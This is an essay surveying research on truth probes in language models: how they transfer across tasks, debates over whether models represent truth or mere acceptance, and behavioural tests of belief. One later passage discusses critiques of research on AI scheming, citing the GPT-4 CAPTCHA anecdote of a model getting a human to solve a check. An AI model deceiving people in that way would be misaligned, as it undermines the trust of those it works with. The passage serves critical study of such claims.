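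They then retrained the probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so that each probe used only some of the 3,584 numbers in an activation. The probes performed about as well as before, but probes for different tasks used mostly different numbers. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of them, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. When the researchers plotted the activations so that similar ones lay close together, the points grouped mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

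Probes transferred among three sets of questions that call for factual recall, but not between those sets and the biology questions or mathematics problems. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and mostly other datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training on more tasks didn't close the gap. A probe trained on six of the question sets did clearly worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also tried to build the seventh direction out of the other six:

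θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the six existing probes, and the researchers chose the weights α using labelled answers from the seventh set. This combination performed worse than the seventh set's own probe, so part of that probe must lie outside what the other six can produce together. A more complex classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six sets.

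These results are compatible with those of Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose broadly trained probes were about 70% accurate on unseen tasks. A specialised probe could use the same general signal and do better by also using cues that work only on its own task.

The gap matters either way for anyone who wants to use such a probe to detect errors. Azizian and colleagues tried to ensure that their probes would accept at most 30% of wrong answers as right on an unseen task. Without adjustment, the probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious adjustment lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

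*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the signals for different skills are not entirely separate. The study examined individual units in the small neural networks inside each layer. It ranked the units by how well each one's strength picked out the right answer to multiple-choice questions, then tested the best ones on other datasets. In Gemma-2-2B, the selected units beat guessing on every other dataset. On science questions with eight options, where guessing gets 12.5% right, units selected on dialogues got 55% and units selected on the science questions themselves got 75%. If the tasks relied on entirely separate parts of the model, the units selected on dialogues should have done no better than guessing. The penalty used by Azizian and colleagues may exaggerate the separation, because when several numbers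 carry the same information, it can keep one and discard the rest.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also complicates the case for several signals. It reports that probes mostly kept working when the style of language changed but could fail when moved from one collection of medical exam questions to another. Both collections require much the same skill, so the failure more likely comes from peculiarities of the datasets than from two kinds of medical truth. The same could be true of some failures between more distant tasks.

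### Recall, counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing the statements themselves. Their factual tasks all draw on knowledge of city locations but differ in how many steps it takes to check a statement. Their three arithmetic tasks increase the number of operations one at a time. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four assistant models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with some examples shortened.

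| Task | What checking requires | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
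| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

Probes reached almost perfect AUROCs on F0 to F3. A model can solve F3 by checking the two cities separately, even though it looks like a counting task. On F4, which has no such shortcut, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. To find the cause, Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list. Most of the drop came when they added a third city, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. The need to count seems to make truth harder for probes to read.

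The choice of layer also changes what a probe learns. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on the affirmative statements of F0 classified them almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 it reversed true and false on the negated statements of F1, and it worked on both sets only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues traced this to the general and polarity-sensitive directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was falling.

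Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a temporary stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This limits Bürger and colleagues' claim, but it also supports the general view, because one direction dominates in the later layers for simple facts. The depth at which this change occurs may vary between models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found an almost complete reversal at layer 14 of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones.

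The strongest evidence for separate signals comes from the harder tasks at layer 25, well past the reversal. F3 and F4 both concern the locations of cities and use nearly the same wording, yet a probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the F4 statements were true, and the F3 probe missed most of it.

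The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on A1 did much worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and one trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. But when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59 on A3, so there was little signal for any probe to find. The model may not have worked out the answer, and Poulis and colleagues did not test whether it could. They also note that the harder statements are longer, which could affect the probes too.

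The boundaries seem to depend on how much computation the model needs to tell whether a statement is true, rather than on subject matter. The A1 probe, trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on the geographical statements of F0 to F2. One-step arithmetic and simple geography thus shared a direction, while two tasks about cities did not.

Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement with the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For F0 to F2, the two versions gave directions almost at right angles, although the truth of the statements was unchanged. But probes trained with differently worded instructions closely agreed with one another. Instructions also improved transfer in some cases. The A1 probe's average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred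 weakly, reached 0.96. In the two Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on the counting tasks improved.

Putting "Green table running bright." before the statement and the same "Answer:" cue after it also shifted the direction, though less, and did not improve transfer. Removing "Answer:" from the real instruction brought the direction back close to that of the bare statement. The model is about to answer at that cue, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no" instead of an assessment the model makes as it reads. If so, the two perpendicular directions would correspond to two stages of one judgment, and counting them as two kinds of truth would be misleading.

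Mixing different kinds of fact also makes truth harder to detect. Vicidomini compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the direction along which the true and false versions differ most. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B this direction reached an AUROC of 0.79 on one collection of facts but only 0.64 on a mixture of that collection and TruthfulQA. He concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. As further evidence, he found that the angles between the directions for different categories of fact followed a similar pattern in 14 models, which random error would not produce.

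However, an ordinary logistic regression probe reached 0.84 on the same mixture, close to its 0.85 on the first collection alone. This probe also scores statements along a single direction, so one direction could separate true from false statements in the mixture fairly well, although it was not the direction along which they differed most.

### Nearly independent directions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, made one of the boldest claims for separate signals. They gave five assistant models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions followed by a right or wrong answer. For each of about fifty questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and averaged the differences. They computed one direction this way from ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), one from the high-school biology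 questions in MMLU (a large exam benchmark), and one from TruthfulQA.

No two of these directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest similarity was 0.10. These directions are much closer to perpendicular than those Azizian and colleagues reported. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent factual correctness, common-sense coherence and "calibrated truthfulness" in independent parts of their activation space.

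Armstrong and colleagues' own transfer results did not fit this claim well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 percentage points over choosing the answer with the highest model probability, but the direction computed from the biology questions themselves did not improve it. They attributed this to a noisy estimate, because MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 sample questions per subject, some of them borderline. But a noisy estimate will differ from the science direction even if the model uses the same signal for both subjects.

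The results on TruthfulQA fit the claim better. In the three smallest models, the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45. But TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so its direction could reflect features typical of its right answers, such as denying a popular belief, rather than a separate notion of truth. The separation between the two directions also varied by model. Their cosine similarity was 0.30 in Gemma-2-2B and almost zero in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

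In Llama-3.1-8B, using the TruthfulQA direction to choose answers raised accuracy on that benchmark from 29% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains knowledge that its usual answers don't reflect, but a direction could also produce a gain if it had only captured what right answers on TruthfulQA look like. Orgad and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from other question sets. When they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to a question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, chiefly those where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

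### True statements and correct answers

Part of the disagreement with the general view arises because researchers test different things. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. tested whether a model's own answer was correct. Poulis et al. and Vicidomini tested whether a given statement was true, as Marks and Tegmark and Bürger et al. had done. Armstrong et al. write of correctness, but their model only read candidate answers written by others, so their experiment is closer to a test of given statements.

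A model can compare a statement with the information it has stored. Its own answers usually come from that same information, so they would match it even when it is wrong. A perfect signal for what the model treats as true would therefore mark many of its mistakes as true. A probe for correct answers has to rely on something else, and the difficulty of the question is an obvious candidate. Orgad and colleagues used a probe at the end of trivia questions to predict whether the Mistral assistant would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.76. The model had not yet begun its answer, so the probe could not have been checking that answer against the facts.

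*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, activations were better than simple features of the prompt, such as the question's category, at predicting whether answers were correct, but by at most about 3 percentage points. The paper argues that a model must represent its decision to answer or refuse, because it makes that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct. Trivia questions and mathematics problems are hard for largely different reasons, so probes that rely on difficulty should transfer poorly between the two, even in a model with a perfectly general signal for the truth of the statements it reads.

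Researchers who use ready-made statements can pair each fact with a false version, so that the question's difficulty doesn't reveal which version is true. They have also mostly used simple facts. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. also find transfer within factual recall, so the two sides agree more than their titles suggest.

The distinction does not explain the counting results. Poulis and colleagues used ready-made statements about well-known cities, and their F3 probe still missed a signal in F4 that another probe could read. Supporters of a single signal can reply that the largest of these models had only 9 billion parameters, and that larger models handled negation and new topics better in earlier experiments. Nobody has run the counting tasks on a model large enough to count the cities easily.

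## The case that truthfulness is a human category read into the model

Researchers sort sentences into true and false before they look inside the model, whether they then find one truth signal or several. Sceptics doubt that this division belongs to the model. In a 2022 paper that Levinstein and Herrmann discuss, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that the special connection between some word sequences and truth "is apparent only to the humans who are asking questions". Shanahan allowed that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but someone who says Wikipedia knew where Burundi is doesn't mean it literally.

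Tracking truth may help a model predict text, but this shows only that a model could distinguish true from false, not that it does. If it doesn't, the probes must be detecting something else.

### Three versions of the charge

The charge that researchers read truth into models can take three forms, and different evidence bears on each.

The most radical version of this case is that the probe creates a distinction the model lacks. This is a real danger in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a flat boundary in that space can divide up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up. A linear probe trained on a few hundred sentences could therefore match their labels perfectly even if the labels were random, but it would then do no better than guessing on new sentences. Truth probes do much better than guessing on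 new sentences of the same kind, and Bao and colleagues found that this success almost disappears when the model's parameters are random.

These tests don't rule out a subtler version of the objection. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own opinions. A probe might likewise combine information in the activations into a true-or-false classification that the model itself never makes. The evidence for this would be a direction that separates true sentences from false ones well but doesn't affect the output when experimenters shift the activations along it. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, shifting the activations changed the model's true-or-false answers, which counts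 against the objection for the tasks they tested.

A more moderate objection is that the model does distinguish between statements, but by whether people say or accept them. To test this, researchers need statements on which accepted opinion and fact differ, and these are hard to use. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained only on text from before then would probably treat the bacterial explanation as false, but so would a careful reader who cared only about the truth and had only the same texts. Researchers therefore can't tell from the model's score whether it has a false belief or a record of what people accept.

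Statements that nobody has asserted or denied make a better test, provided the model can work out the answer. Probably nobody has ever written "48,317 + 26,905 = 75,222". A probe that classifies many such sums correctly can't be detecting what people have said, although it might still be detecting what people would accept if they checked. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons come close to this test. Few people have probably written "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" or its opposite, yet the 70-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones.

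The remaining possibility is that the model sorts statements by a distinction of its own that only partly overlaps with true and false. Marks and Tegmark suspected this of small models, which seemed to represent how closely two terms are associated. Systematic errors would be evidence for it, such as early probes reversing true and false on negated sentences. Further evidence would be a model separating statements that researchers give the same label.

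### Why accurate probes cannot settle the matter

Levinstein and Herrmann use a familiar example to explain how truth probes can go wrong. A classifier trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, may instead learn to tell grass from sand. It will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand, but a corresponding remedy is only partly available for truth probes.

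Researchers need sentences that the model is in a position to know about and that they can label without dispute. This requirement excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal", or that a higher minimum wage will increase unemployment. Herrmann and Levinstein add that it excludes the correctness of string theory and most questions about future events, which are among the claims people would most like a model's view on. The remaining sentences concern settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. The true sentences are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, present in textbooks, believed by most Westerners and socially acceptable to assert.

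High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects truth rather than scientific acceptance. If the two differed on 60 of the 6,084 statements in Azaria and Mitchell's collection, a perfect detector of acceptance would still be 99% accurate, higher than Levinstein and Herrmann achieved on any topic with probes meant to detect truth. Errors in the labels weaken this evidence further. The collection includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A probe learns to predict the labels, so if they repeat textbook mistakes, a detector of textbook claims will outscore a perfect detector of truth.

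Researchers can rule out some of the rival properties one at a time. Adding negated sentences ruled out "true and contains no negation", and rewording the sentences would rule out "true and in the style of Wikipedia". Including common misconceptions helps separate truth from popular belief. Acceptance by scientists is much harder to rule out, because researchers would need statements that scientists accept but the researchers know to be false, and scientists usually stop accepting a statement once researchers can show it is false.

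The coincidence argument implies that accuracy alone can't show whether a probe detects truth or acceptance, but it isn't evidence that any particular probe detects acceptance. The argument also applies to people. If a schoolchild labelled all 6,084 statements correctly, the answers alone wouldn't show whether the child was tracking truth or what the textbook says. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for evidence beyond accuracy, including evidence that the model uses the signal to produce its output, but they don't conclude that models lack beliefs.

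### Adding a third answer

Probes with two labels classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that such probes may reflect the researchers' labelling choices rather than the model's own representations. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no information about whether it is true.

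One study sorts statements into three categories. A statement counts as true for a model if what the model learned supports it strongly enough, false if what the model learned supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both lack enough support. The researchers collected more than 22,000 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, about half of them negated. Nobody knows exactly what a model has learned, so they invented names for the "neither" statements, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

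Their method trains one probe for each category and combines the three scores into probabilities. It examines every token instead of only the last, because nothing in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true or false until the word "Latvia". They compared it with probes trained only on true and false statements, including those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues. For the comparison, they counted a statement as "neither" when these probes didn't assign it exactly one label. The two-way probes still often confidently classified statements about invented cities and medicines as true or false. The three-way probe did much better and also transferred better between the three subjects.

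This result counts against the charge that probes create the whole distinction, because true and false statements remained separable after the third category was added. It also gives some support to the idea that the model's division differs from the usual human labels. However, the invented statements contain names the model has never seen, so the "neither" probe may detect strange names rather than a lack of support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation and suggest using more natural examples. One possibility is a true statement about a real village too obscure for the model to know. If the model's categories depend on support, this statement should group with those about invented cities, even though it is true.

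Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not the opposite of the direction for "false", and concluded that models don't store the two as opposite ends of one axis. This conclusion is less secure, because the design of the probes could produce the same result. Suppose the activations of true statements average (1,0), those of false statements (−1,0) and those of "neither" statements (0,3). True and false statements then lie at opposite ends of the first axis. But a probe for "true" has to separate true statements from both other groups, which together average (−0.5, 1.5), so its difference-of-means direction is (1.5, −1.5). By the same calculation, the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to the direction for "true".

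Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their probes with support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. In this example, that method gives the "true" and "false" directions a cosine of −0.8, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Their probes also had to separate "Latvia" from earlier words such as "city", which gives the two directions another component in common. The angle between them is therefore weak evidence of how the model relates truth to falsehood.

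They also tested whether the directions affect the output. They gave a model an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted the activation of its last token, and measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's difference of means. The method of Bürger and colleagues, which uses only true and false statements, reached 0.41. A direction can therefore have nearly as large an effect without the third category, which is hard to explain if the division into true and false comes only from the labels.

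### Concepts that humans may lack

"Neither true nor false" is still a category that people understand, but models might also sort statements in ways that people don't. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses this possibility for neural networks in general, without applying it to truth. (Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.) The paper compares the concepts a machine uses with those humans understand. Some of the machine's concepts may be new to humans but learnable with effort or a good explanation. Others, which the paper calls alien concepts, may be effectively untranslatable.

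If a model's behaviour depends largely on alien concepts, researchers can't explain it in human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think that interpretability research depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of what matters for the behaviour of such systems. They don't argue that the conjecture is true, and leave others to prove or refute it.

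A truth probe trained on human labels couldn't reveal a concept that humans don't have, because it finds whichever direction best matches the labels. If the model used a different concept that agreed with truth on 90% of the sentences, the probe might reach 90% accuracy, and the other 10% would look like noise. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a similar point about a method for finding concepts in image classifiers, which can't find concepts unknown to humans because researchers have to supply examples of the concept they are looking for. Even for a human concept, the examples may mislead researchers. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of pictures, a direction that seems to represent basketballs may represent the colour orange.

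There is good evidence that networks use features people don't. Image classifiers can recognise sweaters by fine textures that people ignore, and can label a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture too slight for people to notice. But researchers can often adapt a trained network to a new task with little extra data, so it must have learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful non-human ones are more numerous. None of this evidence concerns truth, and most of it comes from older image classifiers.

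Humans share concepts partly because they need to communicate about the world. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that training neural networks imposes no such requirement, so we shouldn't expect networks to arrive at human concepts by accident. This is a further reason for doubt, and a strong one for networks that learn from pixels. It is weaker for language models, because people wrote most of their training text in order to communicate. That text is full of corrections, denials, arguments over facts and uses of the word "true". Acquiring the concepts people use would help a model predict what they write after someone makes a mistake.

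But that reply also strengthens the charge that models track what people accept as true. In the training text, people affirm and correct statements according to what they believe. "Accepted by scientists" is as human a concept as "true", and probably easier to learn from text. Training on human text therefore makes alien concepts less likely, but it doesn't show that the model has the concept of truth.

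### What Tarski's theorem rules out

A logical argument seems to give a quicker result. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) applies this idea to probes, using the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe labels it true, and true if the probe labels it false, so either label is wrong. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can capture truth exactly for a language rich enough to describe that probe. English is rich enough, and the argument applies whether or not the probe is linear.

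Jansma tried this on a small scale, training a probe on 120 sentences with the model Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. Its results on sentences about its own score followed no sensible pattern. The probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the cause.

Scores between 0 and 1 solve part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" scores x, it should also score 1 − x, which is consistent when x = 0.5. But the problem returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if it scores 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0.

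The argument is sound, but it rules out only an exact probe for all of English. A contradiction arises only if we assume the probe never makes mistakes. With a real probe, the experimenter can look up the score. If the score is "false", the sentence is true and the probe has misclassified one sentence, but it could still be right about every city, chemical element and Spanish word. Marks and Tegmark limited their claim to simple factual statements, which don't mention probes, and Tarski showed how a richer language can define truth for a simpler one. Jansma agrees that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases.

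The argument also applies to people. A team of fact-checkers that has to mark every sentence true or false would fail on "The fact-checkers will mark this sentence false". We wouldn't conclude from this that they have no concept of truth, or that their verdicts on other sentences are useless.

### The comparison with ape language

A better reason for caution comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when several groups tried to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long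 and repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes kept signing until they got what they wanted, a possibility that earlier researchers hadn't tested.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers don't want). They criticise its reliance on anecdotes, its lack of control conditions and its readiness to describe models as having intentions. One of their examples is GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, which Marks and Tegmark also cite. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested hiring someone online and operated the web browser. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so others can't check how much encouragement the model received.

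Their criticism applies only partly to truth probes. Like Nim's trainers, researchers who train a probe on labelled sentences supply the answers they hope to find. But they then test the probe on sentences it hasn't seen and report how often it fails. They have also tested more mundane explanations, using the kind of control conditions that ape research lacked. Bao and colleagues' experiment included random parameters, and Marks and Tegmark's included likely and unlikely text.

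The warning about language applies more directly. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a network that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't necessarily know whether the computer it runs on is indoors. Similarly, a model whose activations differ between true and false sentences written by others may not know when it is lying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The paper recommends judging each capacity on its own evidence rather than assuming that every psychological description of a model is wrong.

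### The opposite bias

Researchers can also be too reluctant to credit a model with an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. One is to conclude from a poor performance that the ability is missing, when something else about the task got in the way. In an experiment they discuss, researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical competence than the answers did, because answering also requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar.

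The same problem may affect research on truth. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models directly whether statements were true, false or neither, the models tended to overuse one answer. For example, the 14-billion-parameter assistant version of Qwen-2.5 chose "false" too often. It may not distinguish the categories well, or it may handle this kind of multiple-choice question badly.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other error mechanistic chauvinism, meaning the denial that a system has an ability because it works differently from a human. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method. Memorising a huge table of sums would not be enough, because the model would fail on sums outside the table. By this standard of generality, a model may distinguish true from false statements even if it does so in a way unlike human judgment. But its signal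 would have to work on new kinds of statement, and many probes fail on these.

This standard resolves an objection to the method a model uses, but not the charge that its signal represents something other than truth. A model could have a general and reliable method of working out what scientists accept, and its signal could still represent scientific acceptance rather than truth.

One objection is that human abilities are the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of a system that thinks in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they recommend using these as a guide to what to look for rather than as conditions a model must meet. For truth, this means starting with human labels and revising them if the results don't fit. One such revision is to add a third category for statements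 about which the model has no information. If obscure truths turned out to group with statements about invented cities, researchers might do better to replace "true" and "false" with "supported" and "contradicted" by what the model has learned.

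## The case for attributing beliefs without finding an internal signal

Researchers who look for truth signals assume that a model's activations can show whether it takes anything to be true. Some philosophers think that having beliefs doesn't depend on what researchers find in the activations. People attributed beliefs to one another based on behaviour, often correctly, long before anyone understood the brain, and these philosophers would judge language models in the same way.

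### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up, and the second is to work from its design, as people do with a hammer. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. In a 1981 passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, Dennett wrote that anything this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

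Under the definition Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave in 2025, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Philosophers call this view interpretationism.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge whether attributing beliefs and desires predicts behavior "sufficiently well" by asking whether the predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts little, because nothing independent of the fall indicates when the apple has this desire. Saying that a person wants coffee predicts much more, such as that they will stop after a few cups and may want another the next day. The test can also overrule first impressions. ELIZA, a simple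 chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it had beliefs, but the hypothesis that it looks up stock replies would better predict its mistakes.

Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. One could in principle explain this by tracing the calculations through billions of parameters, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people. This kind of explanation can also work when the model invents a detail. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge.

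On this view, the lack of a truth direction wouldn't show a lack of beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that aliens with an entirely different internal structure could have beliefs if they behaved much as humans do. They also expect that advances in interpretability won't undermine the case for beliefs, just as advances in neuroscience haven't shown that people lack them. Contradictory behaviour would count against attributing beliefs to a model. If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about Lu, the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would stop predicting anything, and if it did so on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs. By the same reasoning, a perfect truth direction wouldn't be enough to give such a model beliefs.

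Besides good predictions, representationalists look for an internal state that has the right content and functions as a belief. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a personal detail that the model uses later in the conversation. An interpretationist could attribute a belief to the model on that evidence alone, whereas a representationalist would also look for a representation of the detail in the model's processing.

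### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early behavioural test of whether models draw simple inferences. Ward and colleagues checked whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". Models did so with varying consistency. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question answering gives only a narrow view of belief.

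*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, September 2026) sets a harder test. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that one quantity should predict both its decisions and its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. It read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. It also predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

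Each case came with 16 prompts, which the model answered separately. Three asked how likely the event was, in the form of a number, a five-point scale or a choice of ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the choice in three ways, at four different thresholds. For example, the model might have to:

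- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise;
- decide whether to screen when missing a case costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

All three should lead to the same decision, because the bet and the screening both become worthwhile at a probability of 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation was

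logit(probability of "yes") = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), and α and β are constants for each prompt. Suppose α is 4.4 and β is 2 for a screening prompt. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 0.10. At z = 0.20 it recommends screening about 84% of the time, and at z = 0.05 about 18% of the time. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so that a higher z always made "yes" more likely. Without restrictions of this kind, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

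They estimated the constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the concordance (a version of AUROC that also works for answers with more than two values) was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the answers, made no detectable difference.

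The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two domains and two ways of presenting the decision, then predicted decisions in a third domain, presented in a third way. For the best models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is the wide coverage that Lederman and Mahowald ask for. Weaker models were less consistent and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision.

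Asking a capable model directly for a probability worked almost as well as the full procedure. In the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The test measures coherence rather than accuracy, so a model with mistaken beliefs about who has kidney disease could still do well. Because the test needs no access to activations, Smolin and Wilder could include two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

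### One number, many mechanisms

The single number z describes the model's view of one question about one case. Its success shows that the model's answers about a particular patient fit together, but not that the model uses a single internal truth signal for both patients and werewolves. A model with entirely separate signals for medicine and games could fit the equation perfectly, because no case in the study involves both. The relationship between a degree of belief and a decision, rather than a direction in the activations, carried over between domains.

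Even for one patient, z needn't correspond to a single quantity inside the model. Two programs that assess kidney disease could give identical answers in different ways. The first calculates a risk of 0.2 and compares it with the threshold in each prompt. The second has 16 separate routines, each of which combines age, blood pressure and diabetes in the same proportions. Because their answers match, Smolin and Wilder's method would infer the same z for both. As Williams and colleagues note, many different algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. To tell the programs apart, a researcher would have to change something inside them and see which answers changed.

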